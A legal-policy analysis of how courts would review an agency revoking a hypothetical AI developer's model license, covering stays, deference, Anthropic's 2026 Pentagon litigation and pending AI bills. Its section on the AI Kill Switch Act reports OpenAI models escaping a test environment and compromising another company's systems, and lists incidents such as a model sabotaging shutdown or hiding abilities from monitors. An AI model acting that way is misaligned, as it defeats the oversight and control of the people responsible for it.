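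The Court distinguished such predictions from "simple findings of fact", so *Baltimore Gas* would not protect a mistake about how many novices finished the trial. *De Novo Review Is Working* (2026), by the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, which supports *Loper Bright*, says it is unsettled whether *Baltimore Gas* is consistent with that decision. The two seem compatible as long as the agency is actually making a prediction. If the agency presented its reading of "trained using" as a technical judgment, a court should still treat it as a question of law and decide it independently.

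Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the Court ruled against an agency in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The agency had scrapped a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars because manufacturers planned to install belts that owners could easily detach. All nine justices agreed that it should have considered requiring airbags alone. The Court listed four signs of an arbitrary decision: the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, contradicted its own evidence, or gave an explanation too implausible to reflect expertise. Mark and Scher infer that an AI agency would need evidence for its evaluation criteria and would have to apply them consistently.

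If Oxbow had offered to limit biology questions to vetted laboratories and the agency's order never mentioned the offer, the agency would have made the same kind of mistake as ignoring airbags. A court would probably accept the agency's judgment if the agency had answered that stolen passwords would defeat the restriction.

Two recent decisions seem to conflict on how much an agency must explain. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Environmental Protection Agency had written a smog plan for 23 states. Commenters asked whether its pollution limits would still make sense if some states dropped out, and courts later put the plan on hold in about half of the 23. Five justices blocked the plan during the lawsuit because they thought the agency had probably failed to answer the comments properly. Justice Barrett, dissenting with three others, thought that nobody had raised the objection clearly and that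 the agency's method did not depend on the number of states.

A year later, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Court upheld a federal board's approval of a Utah railway that would carry crude oil. Opponents said the board should have studied the drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Deference Squared* (2025), all eight participating justices ruled for the railway, and five of them joined an opinion giving agencies "substantial deference" on choices that depend on facts and policy. The majority distinguished *Loper Bright* because the board was using its discretion, not interpreting a statute.

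The railway board explained why it left out the drilling and refining, while the majority in *Ohio* saw no real answer from the agency to the objection. Oxbow should therefore put its objections in the record early and in detail, and the agency should answer each serious one. *Seven County* may also apply less broadly than its language suggests, because it concerned a statute that requires agencies to study environmental effects but does not tell them what to decide. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says it is unclear whether the decision clarified, modified or created a standard. An AI agency could also cite the D.C. Circuit's Anthropic ruling, which called for "more deference" on national security.

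### When the safety test changes

AI researchers revise their safety tests often, so a developer will sometimes fail a test that did not exist when it released its model. Updating the tests by formal regulation would be slow. Mark and Scher say it would take up to 90 days of White House review, then 30 to 60 days of public comment, then up to 90 more days of review, in addition to the time needed to write the rule. They want Congress to provide exceptions to this process. Without them, the agency will be tempted to put its tests in informal guidance, which it can change quickly.

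The Supreme Court considered a complaint about changing guidance in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025). Companies had asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell flavored liquids for e-cigarettes. The agency's guidance had said that long-term studies would probably not be necessary. The FDA then denied the applications, largely because they lacked strong scientific evidence that these flavors helped adult smokers more than tobacco-flavored products did. According to the law firm Carlton Fields, the agency had also called marketing plans "critical" but then declined to read them in order to save time.

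The Fifth Circuit called this a "surprise switcheroo" and ruled for the companies, but the Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. An agency may change its position if it acknowledges the change, gives good reasons and considers how far people have seriously relied on the old position. But the Court found the denials consistent enough with the guidance, which another law firm, Wiggin and Dana, describes as ambiguous and full of caveats.

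Oxbow would have a stronger complaint than the e-cigarette companies because it had relied on an actual license. The companies were applicants, and the statute required them to show that their products were appropriate for public health. Many had been selling without authorization because the FDA was not enforcing the law against them. The Court held that a belief about future enforcement "is not a 'serious reliance interest'" (quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Upholds FDA’s Denial Of Marketing Authorization For Flavored E-Cigarettes*, 2025).

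A license would not protect Oxbow from every new test. If researchers discover a better way to detect dangerous knowledge, the agency should use it on models already on sale. The agency would need to say that the test is new, explain why the old one missed the problem, and consider what the change costs developers. Its case would be weaker if it punished Oxbow for skipping a test that nobody had announced. In *FCC v. Fox* (2012), the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against broadcasters because the FCC had not given them fair notice of the standard.

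The FDA's failure to read the marketing plans is still a warning for regulated companies. The agency argued that reading them would have changed nothing, because it had read and rejected similar plans from other companies. The justices sent that issue back to the lower court, according to *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, L.L.C* (2025) by the Washington Legal Foundation, which had supported the companies. An AI agency that ignored Oxbow's description of its safety filter could try the same defense by pointing to similar filters that had failed elsewhere.

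### Why revocation and not a fine

Courts rarely second-guess an agency's choice of sanction. In *Butz v. Glover Livestock Commission Co.* (1973), an Arkansas stockyard company had deliberately recorded low weights for its customers' animals despite earlier warnings. The Department of Agriculture suspended its registration for 20 days. An appeals court found this too harsh compared with the department's treatment of others. The Supreme Court restored the suspension, holding that a court may overturn a sanction only if it is "unwarranted in law" or "without justification in fact". A sanction within the agency's powers is not invalid just because other offenders got a lighter one.

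If a rival's model gave novices about as much help as Oxbow's and the rival only paid a fine, Oxbow could not win on the difference in penalty alone. But it could cite *State Farm* to argue that the agency had to explain why it treated similar cases differently. In Anthropic's case, Judge Lin similarly faulted the Pentagon for not showing that it had considered milder measures. The agency might answer that the rival had cooperated and Oxbow had not. One sentence saying so in the order, supported by evidence, would probably be enough.

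Congress could make courts review revocations more closely by allowing the agency to revoke a license only if it finds that no lesser sanction would protect the public. The agency would then have to consider a restricted release or outside monitoring in every case, and a court could check whether the record supported the agency's finding.

### The agency's own reasons and record

A court judges an order by the reasons the agency gave when it issued the order. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its stock during a reorganization, and the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them convert those shares on the same terms as other holders. The Commission said that earlier court decisions required the refusal. The Supreme Court found that they did not, and would not uphold the order on policy grounds that the Commission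 had not relied on. The Commission then reached the same result on policy grounds, and the Court upheld it in 1947.

If the agency revoked Oxbow's license over the virus finding, its lawyers could not defend the order in court by arguing that Oxbow also had weak security. They also could not normally introduce the results of a second trial, finished after the revocation, in which 20 of 30 novices succeeded. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a dispute over permission to open a bank, the Supreme Court held that review should focus on the record the agency already had. Oxbow faces the same limit and would have to ask the agency to reopen the case if it had a better trial of its own.

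Courts make a narrow exception for bad faith. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Court rejected a plan to ask about citizenship on the census because the evidence showed that the official explanation was contrived. Oxbow could rely on that decision if it found messages ordering the agency to revoke its license for political reasons. It would have difficulty getting such messages, since a court normally allows a search beyond the agency's record only after a strong showing of bad faith.

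### If part of the order fails

The consequences depend on which part of the decision the court rejects. If the court decides that "trained using" excludes the larger model's computation, the law does not cover Oxbow's model and the agency cannot fix the order with better reasons. If the agency failed to explain why the risk was unacceptable, it can try again on the same evidence. If the court rejects only the sanction, the finding that the model is dangerous still stands, and the agency has to choose a penalty again.

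Oxbow will want its license back while the agency reconsiders. Under the APA, a court shall "hold unlawful and set aside" an agency's unlawful action, and setting aside the revocation would restore the license. But a court can also leave the order in force while the agency redoes it, as the D.C. Circuit did with Hesai's listing. Lawyers call this remand without vacatur. Since *Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1993), the D.C. Circuit has chosen between the two by weighing how serious the error is against how much disruption setting the order aside would cause.

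The government would have a good argument for remand without vacatur if the capability finding was sound and the agency had merely left one of Oxbow's proposals unanswered. Few judges would put a model back online for two months while the agency fixed a gap in its explanation. Oxbow would reply that the words "set aside" rule out the practice, and that an agency whose order stays in force has little reason to hurry. The lawyer Sean Marotta notes in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County* that the Supreme Court has never ruled on remand without vacatur, but he thinks *Seven County* could be read as implicit approval.

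A court can reduce the harm to either side. It might leave the revocation in force for 60 days and set it aside automatically if the agency has not issued a new order by then. It might also set the revocation aside but delay the effect of that ruling for a week, so that the agency can seek a lawful suspension first.

### Does Loper Bright cripple AI regulation?

Some legal scholars expected *Loper Bright* to seriously weaken regulation. In a summary from the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program (2024), one commentator warned that the Court was giving itself power over "a lot of policy calls", and another that industries would lose clear signals from their regulators. By contrast, GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Future is Loper Bright* argues that the decision is unlikely to change the deference courts give to agencies' factual expertise and policy judgment.

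Agencies now seem to lose more often on questions of law. Courts accepted the agency's reading in 52 (57%) of the 91 rulings that Goodwin and Holm counted. *Chevron in the Circuit Courts*, by Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker, found that appeals courts upheld 71% of interpretations between 2003 and 2013. The GW center cites a survey in which courts struck down new rules almost 84% of the time. That figure isn't directly comparable, because a court can accept an agency's reading of the law and still strike down its rule for another reason.

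Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had given them discretion, and only 4 of the 19 in which it called the statute unambiguous. This supports writing express delegations into an AI law, though that win rate probably exaggerates the benefit. Judges often decide together whether Congress delegated a choice and whether the agency stayed within it, so in some of these cases finding a delegation nearly decided the outcome.

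Most revocations would depend on what a model can do and whether the danger is tolerable, and the agency still has the advantage on those questions. The Chinese telephone carriers lost all three of their appeals over revoked authorizations, and the only judge to side with one of them, Judge Bea, did so on a question of law. "Cripples" is therefore too strong. But a legal defeat does more damage than a factual one. Losing on Oxbow's trial results would affect only that case, while losing on the meaning of "trained using" would let every developer distill a large model into a small one and sell it without a license. Under *Chevron*, the agency could have adopted a new reading as training methods changed. Now it would have to persuade Congress to amend the law, unless Congress had already given it the power to define the term.

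## Could litigation take so long that revocation no longer works?

Oxbow's appeal could last a year or more, but the most important ruling, on whether to stay the revocation, may come in the first month. If the court grants the stay, Oxbow can keep selling its model until the judges decide the case, and by then most customers may have moved to a newer one. If the court refuses, the model stays offline throughout the lawsuit, and Oxbow could run out of money before it proves that the agency was wrong.

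### How courts decide whether to grant a stay

The usual test comes from *Nken v. Holder* (2009). Jean Marc Nken, an asylum seeker from Cameroon, asked a federal appeals court to stop the government from deporting him while he challenged the order. The Supreme Court held by seven votes to two that the court should consider four factors:

- whether the applicant has made a strong showing that it is likely to win;
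- whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay;
- whether a stay would substantially injure the other parties;
- where the public interest lies.

The applicant has to justify a stay of the revocation. The two most important factors are whether the applicant is likely to win the case and whether it would suffer irreparable harm without a stay. The other two factors, harm to the opposing party and the public interest, merge into one when the opposing party is the government.

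Harm is irreparable if winning later would not undo it. Chief Justice Roberts wrote in *Nken* that deportation does not automatically count as irreparable, partly because people who won their cases could come back. The government had told the Court that it helped them return, but it admitted in a 2012 letter that this had not accurately described its practice. An AI agency could similarly argue that Oxbow would get its license back if it won. Oxbow should be ready to show how little the license would be worth once its customers and engineers had left.

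Lost money is usually not irreparable harm, because the losing side can pay it back. But the APA does not allow damages against the government, and both courts that heard Anthropic's cases treated losses the company could never recover as irreparable. Oxbow could probably show irreparable harm easily, so the parties would argue about its chances of winning and the danger to the public. Oxbow would have a better chance of winning by challenging the agency's reading of "trained using" than by challenging the virus finding.

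Section 705 of the APA mentions only irreparable injury, but courts generally apply the same four factors.

Some statutes make a stay automatic. Under 49 U.S.C. § 44709, a pilot or airline that appeals the loss of a certificate to the National Transportation Safety Board keeps the certificate during that appeal, unless the Federal Aviation Administration declares an emergency. A Federal Trade Commission order to sell part of a company does not become final until court review ends. Most of the Commission's other orders take effect after 60 days unless someone obtains a stay. Immigration law gave most people in Nken's position an automatic stay until Congress repealed that rule in 1996.

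An automatic stay would make even a weak lawsuit profitable. If Oxbow's license were worth $100 million a month, an invented figure, six months of litigation would be worth $600 million to the company even if it lost. Without an automatic stay, Oxbow would have to persuade a judge to grant one within weeks, often before the judge had seen the full record.

A badly drafted law could also leave it unclear whether a court can grant a stay. The government suggested that the provision governing judicial review of Anthropic's exclusion under section 4713 removed that power. The D.C. Circuit did not decide the question because it refused the stay for other reasons.

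### Two courts, thirteen days apart

Judge Lin granted Anthropic early relief against the Pentagon on March 26, 2026, and the D.C. Circuit refused it on April 8.

Judge Lin treated the loss of constitutional rights as irreparable harm in itself in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), so Anthropic did not have to show that the government had deterred it from speaking. She also found concrete business losses. Three customers, all government contractors, had ended their contracts or received government instructions to do so, and three nearly complete deals worth more than $180 million had collapsed. Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, projected that the company could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

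The government argued that an untrustworthy supplier might sabotage a model used in national security systems. Lin answered that she was not making the Pentagon use Claude. In her separate *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026), she blocked the government-wide ban, used section 705 to postpone the supply chain designation, and left the Pentagon free to switch suppliers by any lawful means. She set Anthropic's bond at $100, which it had to post as security in case the injunction proved wrong.

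Lin delayed her order for seven days so that the government could ask a higher court for an emergency stay. The government appealed but never asked for a stay. On April 3 the General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, restored Anthropic's products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

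The three D.C. Circuit judges found the legal questions "novel and difficult" and decided the motion on the balance of harms, without considering who was likely to win. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but considered it mainly financial. They thought an earlier hearing would have helped the company only by letting it try to keep its contracts, and they saw no evidence that it had stopped speaking out. They also doubted the size of the losses. Dario Amodei had said publicly that the designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers, and had told employees that many people saw the company as heroes.

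The judges weighed this against the burden of making the military "prolong its dealings with an unwanted vendor" during a war. On the company's side, they saw "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They still agreed to hear the case quickly.

The measures before Lin were much broader, which explains much of the disagreement. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that after both rulings Anthropic could not take part in Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies.

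Lin and the D.C. Circuit also disagreed about what counts as harm. If losing a fair hearing matters only because of the money lost as a result, a profitable company will struggle to get a stay on due process grounds. The D.C. Circuit's view of the military's burden is also open to question, because Lin's order suspended a similar designation while letting the Pentagon stop using Claude. The appeals judges had a better point about contractors, since a stay would have let them keep building Claude into products for the military.

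Oxbow could argue that its loss is extensive, because it can't sell the model to anyone without a deployment license. The agency would answer that the danger is extensive too. A court would probably refuse to stay the revocation if a credible test showed that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. If the dispute were about a missing report, Oxbow would have a good chance of getting a stay.

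### How long the cases took

The table counts calendar days. Its last column shows whether each government measure was in force while the company fought it.

| Case | Start | End | Days | Was the measure in force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in California | Directives, February 27, 2026 | Final ruling, August 27, 2026 | 181 | Only until the injunction took effect on April 2 |
| Anthropic in Washington | Notice, March 4, 2026 | Judgment, September 25, 2026 | 205 | Yes |
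| Hesai | First listing, January 31, 2024 | Appeal ruling, August 18, 2026 | 930 | Yes |
| China Telecom at the FCC | Order to explain itself, April 24, 2020 | Vote to revoke, October 26, 2021 | 550 | No, the license remained valid |
| China Telecom in court | Petition, November 15, 2021 | Judgment, December 20, 2022 | 400 | Yes, from January 2022 |

Hesai's case took about thirty months, but the Pentagon's listing kept its full practical effect. China Telecom's lawsuit didn't save its business either, because the D.C. Circuit refused a stay 17 days after the company filed. Only Lin's injunction stopped the government's action for most of a case.

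The FCC's proceeding lasted longer than the court case that followed it. If an AI agency let Oxbow keep selling during a proceeding that long, Oxbow would get more time than most stays would give it. The agency could avoid this by suspending the license before the full hearing, which *Barchi* and *Mallen* allow when the agency has good enough evidence.

### Compared with the life of a model

Leading developers replace their models much faster than courts decide cases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025, and Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. OpenAI began its limited launch of GPT-5.6 in late June 2026. By November it had also released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 (Artificial Analysis, "OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...", November 2026), averaging about one new model every two and a half months.

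At a rate of one new model every 73 days, the expedited case in Washington lasted almost three model generations, the California case lasted about two and a half, and China Telecom's time in court would cover more than five.

Developers often keep selling an older model after its successor appears, so a model's commercial life can be longer than the gap between releases. Suppose Oxbow sells each model for twelve months and the agency revokes one model's license after three. A court on the D.C. Circuit's timetable decides whether to grant a stay 35 days after notice and rules on the case 170 days after that. If it grants the stay, Oxbow can sell the model for those 170 days, which is about 47% of its commercial life and 62% of what remained when the agency acted. If the case spent 400 days in court, a stay would let Oxbow sell the model until its planned retirement.

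Oxbow would be offline for the 35 days before the stay decision unless the court granted a brief administrative stay, which would pause the revocation while judges read the motion. A customer that depends on the model every day may not wait five weeks for the decision.

How much the agency gains from a late victory depends on what the license covers. If it covers one model, Oxbow may have little left to lose by the time the court rules. If it covers the whole company, the ruling will still have a large effect, but a stay could let Oxbow release two or three more capable models in the meantime. The court could avoid that by limiting the stay to the model already on sale.

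An outdated model can still be dangerous. If it can help a novice make a virus, it can still do so after a better model is released. But revoking Oxbow's license late would achieve much less if its competitors were by then lawfully selling models with the same ability.

### Where the time goes

Expediting the case in the D.C. Circuit saved time at first. The court heard oral argument 71 days after Anthropic filed its petition, but then took another 129 days to rule. Part of that time went to extra briefing, according to the court's docket. Two days after the argument, the judges asked for more written submissions, and both sides requested an extra week to prepare them. After Anthropic filed its second petition, the court combined the two cases on June 24 and ordered another round of briefs, which Judge Henderson would not have ordered. That round ended on August 3.

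Some of this delay arose because the Pentagon let Anthropic respond only after excluding it. The Pentagon then reconsidered its decision while the court was reviewing it, and each new agency decision could lead to new arguments. A hearing before the exclusion would also have taken time, but it would have given the judges one finished record.

Suits in several courts can add delay, though the 2026 record is mixed. The government's appeal from Lin's injunction stalled because both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the ruling in Washington, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts. Lin declined to pause the California case, according to Law360's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War et al* (2026), and she finished four weeks before the D.C. Circuit. The larger problem was that the courts issued conflicting orders, so for five months one Pentagon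 designation of Anthropic was in force while the other was not.

A single reviewing court would reduce that problem. The law behind the Washington case provides for review only in the D.C. Circuit and gives companies 60 days from notice to file. Oxbow could still bring an early structural challenge in a district court, as Axon did. Axon spent more than three years just establishing that it could sue there. Such a suit delays a revocation only if a judge pauses the agency's case or the agency chooses to wait.

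Agencies can restart a case by changing their orders. The Pentagon replaced Hesai's first listing after both sides had asked for a ruling on it, so they had to argue the case again. Because Garcia left the new listing in place, Hesai won only a right to more proceedings. Oxbow could likewise win its appeal and still remain closed.

A newer model may even end the lawsuit. Federal courts cannot decide a moot case, one in which a ruling would no longer make a practical difference. If Oxbow withdrew its old model and got a license for a new one, the agency could argue that the case was moot. Oxbow would reply that the revocation still damaged its reputation or counted against it in later applications.

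Garcia's opinion supports that reply. Hesai's place on a newer list did not make its case moot, because the older listing might still be hurting the company and the Pentagon might again act without notice. Courts also make an exception for disputes that are likely to recur between the same parties and always end too soon for full review. In *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court applied this exception to government contracts that lasted less than two years. Many AI models would have shorter commercial lives, but Oxbow would still have to show it could reasonably expect the same treatment again.

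### What a later ruling cannot undo

Suppose a court grants a full stay and Oxbow publishes the model's weights the next day. Thousands of people download them. A year later the agency wins, and Oxbow has to stop distributing the weights, but no order against Oxbow can retrieve the copies. Anyone who has one can run the model on their own hardware and remove its safeguards. The agency should therefore ask the court to forbid publication as a condition of any stay, a condition that could matter more than the stay itself. It would do little harm to Oxbow's business if the company normally sells access through its own servers.

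The same is true of some ordinary uses. A customer who has already obtained instructions for making a pathogen will still have them after judgment. Another developer may have used the model's answers to train a smaller model, which will keep working after Oxbow's model goes offline. If someone steals the weights during the stay, Oxbow's promise to obey the final ruling will not stop the thief from using them.

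Revocation can cause permanent losses for the developer too. Oxbow can recover its license but cannot make former customers cancel contracts with a rival. Its researchers may have taken other jobs, and a start-up may have had to sell itself. If the order also requires Oxbow to delete the weights, complying would destroy what the lawsuit is about. A judge should almost always postpone that part of the order, even when the model should plainly stay offline. Oxbow could store the weights securely, perhaps under outside supervision, until the court rules.

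### Is delay useful?

There is a good argument that slow cases are worth the delay. An agency that has to explain itself to a court may discover that it was wrong, and a president who wants to punish a company must wait while judges read the evidence. Many disputes also end before judgment because the company complies or settles, so anyone who looks only at the longest cases may overestimate how often litigation blocks enforcement.

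The California case supports the claim about errors. By the March hearing, the government's lawyer had acknowledged that he did not know of any way for Anthropic to interfere with Claude after delivery. The most useful correction therefore took less than a month. The remaining five months produced a full record and a final judgment, but were not needed to expose that mistake.

The D.C. Circuit refused Anthropic a stay without first resolving whether, and how, the company could affect its models before or after delivery. Its April 8 order told both sides to address that question. A short hearing on it might have helped the judges more than another round of briefs, although they would still have had to weigh the military's wish to choose its own suppliers.

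Lin's injunction is also evidence that a court can restrain political misuse without causing obvious damage. In August the government asked her to pause her final order for seven days. She refused because the government had followed the injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm. The evidence is limited because the D.C. Circuit had left the Pentagon free to exclude Claude under the other statute. But the injunction also covered civilian agencies, and the government had not shown any harm to them either. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal.

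A stay in a revocation case could be much riskier than that injunction, because it could keep a dangerous model available to the public. The government had weak evidence of urgency in Lin's case, so the case is of little help in estimating how much harm a five-month stay would do if the agency were right about a biological weapons risk.

Not every dispute reaches judgment. The June 2026 export restriction on Anthropic's models ended after 18 days of negotiation, much sooner than any judgment in the table. But China Telecom, Hesai and Anthropic (in its Pentagon dispute) all litigated to judgment. Most of these cases became prominent because someone fought them, so they cannot show how often companies settle.

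A quick settlement doesn't prove the government's demand was lawful. Oxbow would be losing $100 million a month with its model offline, so it might accept conditions a court would have rejected. With a stay, it could keep earning while it negotiated and would have less reason to accept even sensible safeguards. A partial stay that allowed sales to existing customers but blocked new releases would give both sides a reason to settle.

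## What do current bills say about hearings and appeals, and how could they be improved?

Most of the leading proposals for stopping a dangerous AI model would not license developers. A company could release a model unless an official or a judge ordered it to stop. Oxbow would then have no license to lose, so it would have to base a due process claim on its ownership of the model and its contracts with customers. It probably wouldn't be entitled to the warning letter that section 558(c) of the APA guarantees to license holders. It would therefore depend much more on the procedures in the new law.

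Mitt Romney and four other senators introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Senate, 2024), which would have let a new Commerce Department office forbid a model's release. It lapsed about two weeks later, when that Congress ended. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal later introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025), which would require developers to join an Energy Department testing program before deploying a model.

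Two House bills date from July 2026. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would license outside evaluators and let the Commerce secretary suspend a model in an emergency. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would give the Department of Homeland Security a shutdown power. Anthropic wrote the fifth text, a confidential draft that Politico published on October 16, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

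| | 2024 Senate bill | 2025 Senate bill | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A Commerce under secretary | No provision | The Commerce secretary | The Homeland Security secretary | A federal judge, if Commerce asks |
| Notice before the order | No provision | No provision | Yes, unless the risk is too imminent | No provision | Commerce must petition the court |
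| Hearing | None, but two further reviews on request | No provision | Within 30 days of a request | A written petition afterwards | In court |
| Burden of proof | No provision | No provision | The secretary must show "adequate evidence" | No provision | Commerce must make the case |
| Time limits | 90 days for each review | None | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | 48 hours to petition, 5 days to answer | 72 hours for evaluators to report an imminent risk |
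| Court | No provision | No provision | Federal trial court in Washington, then the D.C. Circuit | D.C. Circuit | Federal trial court in Washington |
| In force during a challenge? | No provision | There is no order to challenge | Yes | Yes during the petition; no provision for the court stage | Nothing takes effect until the judge rules |

The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

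### The two Senate bills

The 2024 bill would have given a blocked developer an explanation, a second review by the same office, and an appeal to the Commerce secretary. Each of the three stages could take 90 days, so a company that lost every time could spend about nine months in the department's review process. But the bill did not require the internal appeals, so under the APA the company could have sued over the first prohibition. Because the text names no court, the suit would have gone to a federal district court, and the company could probably have chosen among several. A judge would have applied the APA's ordinary grounds for review and the usual four-factor test for a stay.

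That bill also has a gap that would have hurt the government. It forbids anyone to release a model that the office has prohibited and requires developers to notify the office of their plans, but it doesn't expressly require them to wait for the 90-day review to end. Unless the secretary had closed the gap with regulations on timing, a developer could have given notice and published the weights on the same day.

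Under Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, a model could fail every test and still go on sale, as long as its developer took part in the program and handed over whatever the Energy Department asked for, which might include code, training data and weights. Disputes would therefore be about whether the developer cooperated. The bill does not establish who decides whether a developer has handed over enough, for example when the department asks for training data and receives a sample. A developer that hands over too little faces a fine of at least $1 million a day.

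Oxbow's best option would be to ask for a written decision and sue over it. In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), the Supreme Court unanimously let two landowners challenge an environmental order immediately rather than wait while possible fines built up. If the department never put its position in writing, Oxbow would have to comply or wait for the government to sue.

### The FRONTIER Act from day to day

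The FRONTIER Act has the fullest procedure of the five. The Commerce secretary may suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", which generally means a foreseeable risk, present or impending, that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Before issuing the initial, provisional order, the secretary must give the developer notice, a chance to fix the problem and a chance to be heard, unless the danger is too imminent. If he uses that exception, he must explain in writing why he could not wait. Every order under the act rests on an imminent risk, so secretaries will be tempted to use the exception each time. The written explanation should help a court tell a specific reason from a general one, as the court did in *Hesai*.

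Suppose Commerce serves a provisional order on Oxbow on May 1, without notice. Oxbow has until May 11 to request an expedited hearing, and the secretary must hold the hearing and decide within 30 days of the request. The order lapses on June 15, or seven days after the hearing decision if that comes sooner. To keep the model offline, the secretary must issue a final order before the provisional order lapses. A final order issued on June 15 would last until September 13, and the secretary could renew it for another 90 days after making a new finding on current facts.

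The Constitution probably allows this timetable, since the Supreme Court accepted 90 days for the banker in *Mallen*. At the hearing, Oxbow gets all the information the secretary relied on, which is more than *Ralls* and *Hesai* guarantee. But the secretary chooses the hearing officer, and because the bill omits the words "on the record", Oxbow probably could not insist on an administrative law judge or on cross-examining the graders.

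The act's burden of proof, "adequate evidence", also appears in federal contracting rules for suspending a contractor, where it means enough information to support a reasonable belief. If courts read the act the same way, the secretary could win without showing that the danger is more likely than not. This standard is sensible for the first few weeks of an order, but weak when he can renew the order indefinitely.

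The most serious problem is that no court may review a provisional order until a final one exists, except for claims that the act itself, or the secretary's position under it, is unconstitutional. The secretary could shut Oxbow down on May 1, let the order lapse on June 15 and never have to justify it to a judge. He could not issue another provisional order on the same facts, but six weeks offline might ruin a product launch.

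Federal pesticide law has a better rule. In an emergency, the Environmental Protection Agency can suspend a pesticide before any hearing, but the manufacturer can immediately challenge the order in a district court. The court decides only whether the order was arbitrary or broke the required procedure. Adding this rule to the FRONTIER Act would let courts catch the worst mistakes in days, but government scientists would have to deal with some rushed litigation while preparing for the hearing.

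A provisional or final order also covers modified versions of the model unless the order exempts them. If Oxbow retrains its model to remove a dangerous ability, it may need the secretary's permission to release the repaired version. He must answer such a request within 14 days, so this could be Oxbow's quickest way back to the market.

The act creates one real license, for the outside evaluators. Commerce must revoke it if it finds, for example, that an evaluator's plan is misleading, that the evaluator has lost its independence, or that technology has made its methods obsolete. This list of grounds would probably give an evaluator a property interest in its license. The act leaves the revocation procedure to regulations, so section 558(c) would require the warning letter and the chance to comply. An evaluator with obsolete methods, though, would need time to develop new ones.

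### The Homeland Security shutdown power

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a testing environment and compromised another company's systems, according to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Lieu's office. That page describes a power over systems that "could cause catastrophic harm", but the bill's text is narrower. The secretary may act only after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred, such as a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction, hiding an ability from its monitors, pursuing unintended goals, or causing at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage.

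A test showing that Oxbow's model could help someone make a virus would therefore not be enough. The definition also excludes events during structured testing. A developer could try to argue that this exclusion covers an escape that began inside a test, but the government would have a good counterargument once the model had reached someone else's computers.

After an incident, the government can order a shutdown with no notice, and the bill sets no end date for the order. The developer has 48 hours to petition the department to reconsider. If the department does not answer within five days, the petition automatically fails.

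Treating silence as a refusal gets the company to court sooner, but it also removes the department's main reason to read the petition. It may also leave the court with no explanation to review, because under *Chenery* judges review the agency's own reasons, and the bill does not require the order to include any. The D.C. Circuit might then have to send the case back for an explanation while the model stayed offline. Requiring one page of reasons with the order would avoid this and take officials perhaps an hour.

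The bill requires notice and an opportunity for a hearing before the department fines a developer for disobeying an order, but it provides no hearing on the order itself, which could close the developer's business. Export controls work the same way.

### The unfinished Senate draft

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating another bill. It would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge that decision in federal court (Rozen, 2026, *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*). That sounds like an agency-first design, but the negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have. No text had been published by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

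Under one idea being debated, the Commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the secretary could also block a model because the proof was inadequate, the burden of proof would in effect shift to the developer. Asking for proof of reasonable steps is fairer than asking for proof that a model is safe, because a company can document what it did.

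The talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026). Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that in October Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own framework for catastrophic AI risks.

### Should the agency or the court act first?

Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge before it could act against a model. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to Commerce or the outside evaluators, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. No other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

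Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act differ most in what a judge decides. Both set their damage thresholds at 50 people and $1 billion, but Anthropic's draft covers fewer kinds of danger. Stanciuc lists biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that escape their developer's control, while the FRONTIER Act also names chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons.

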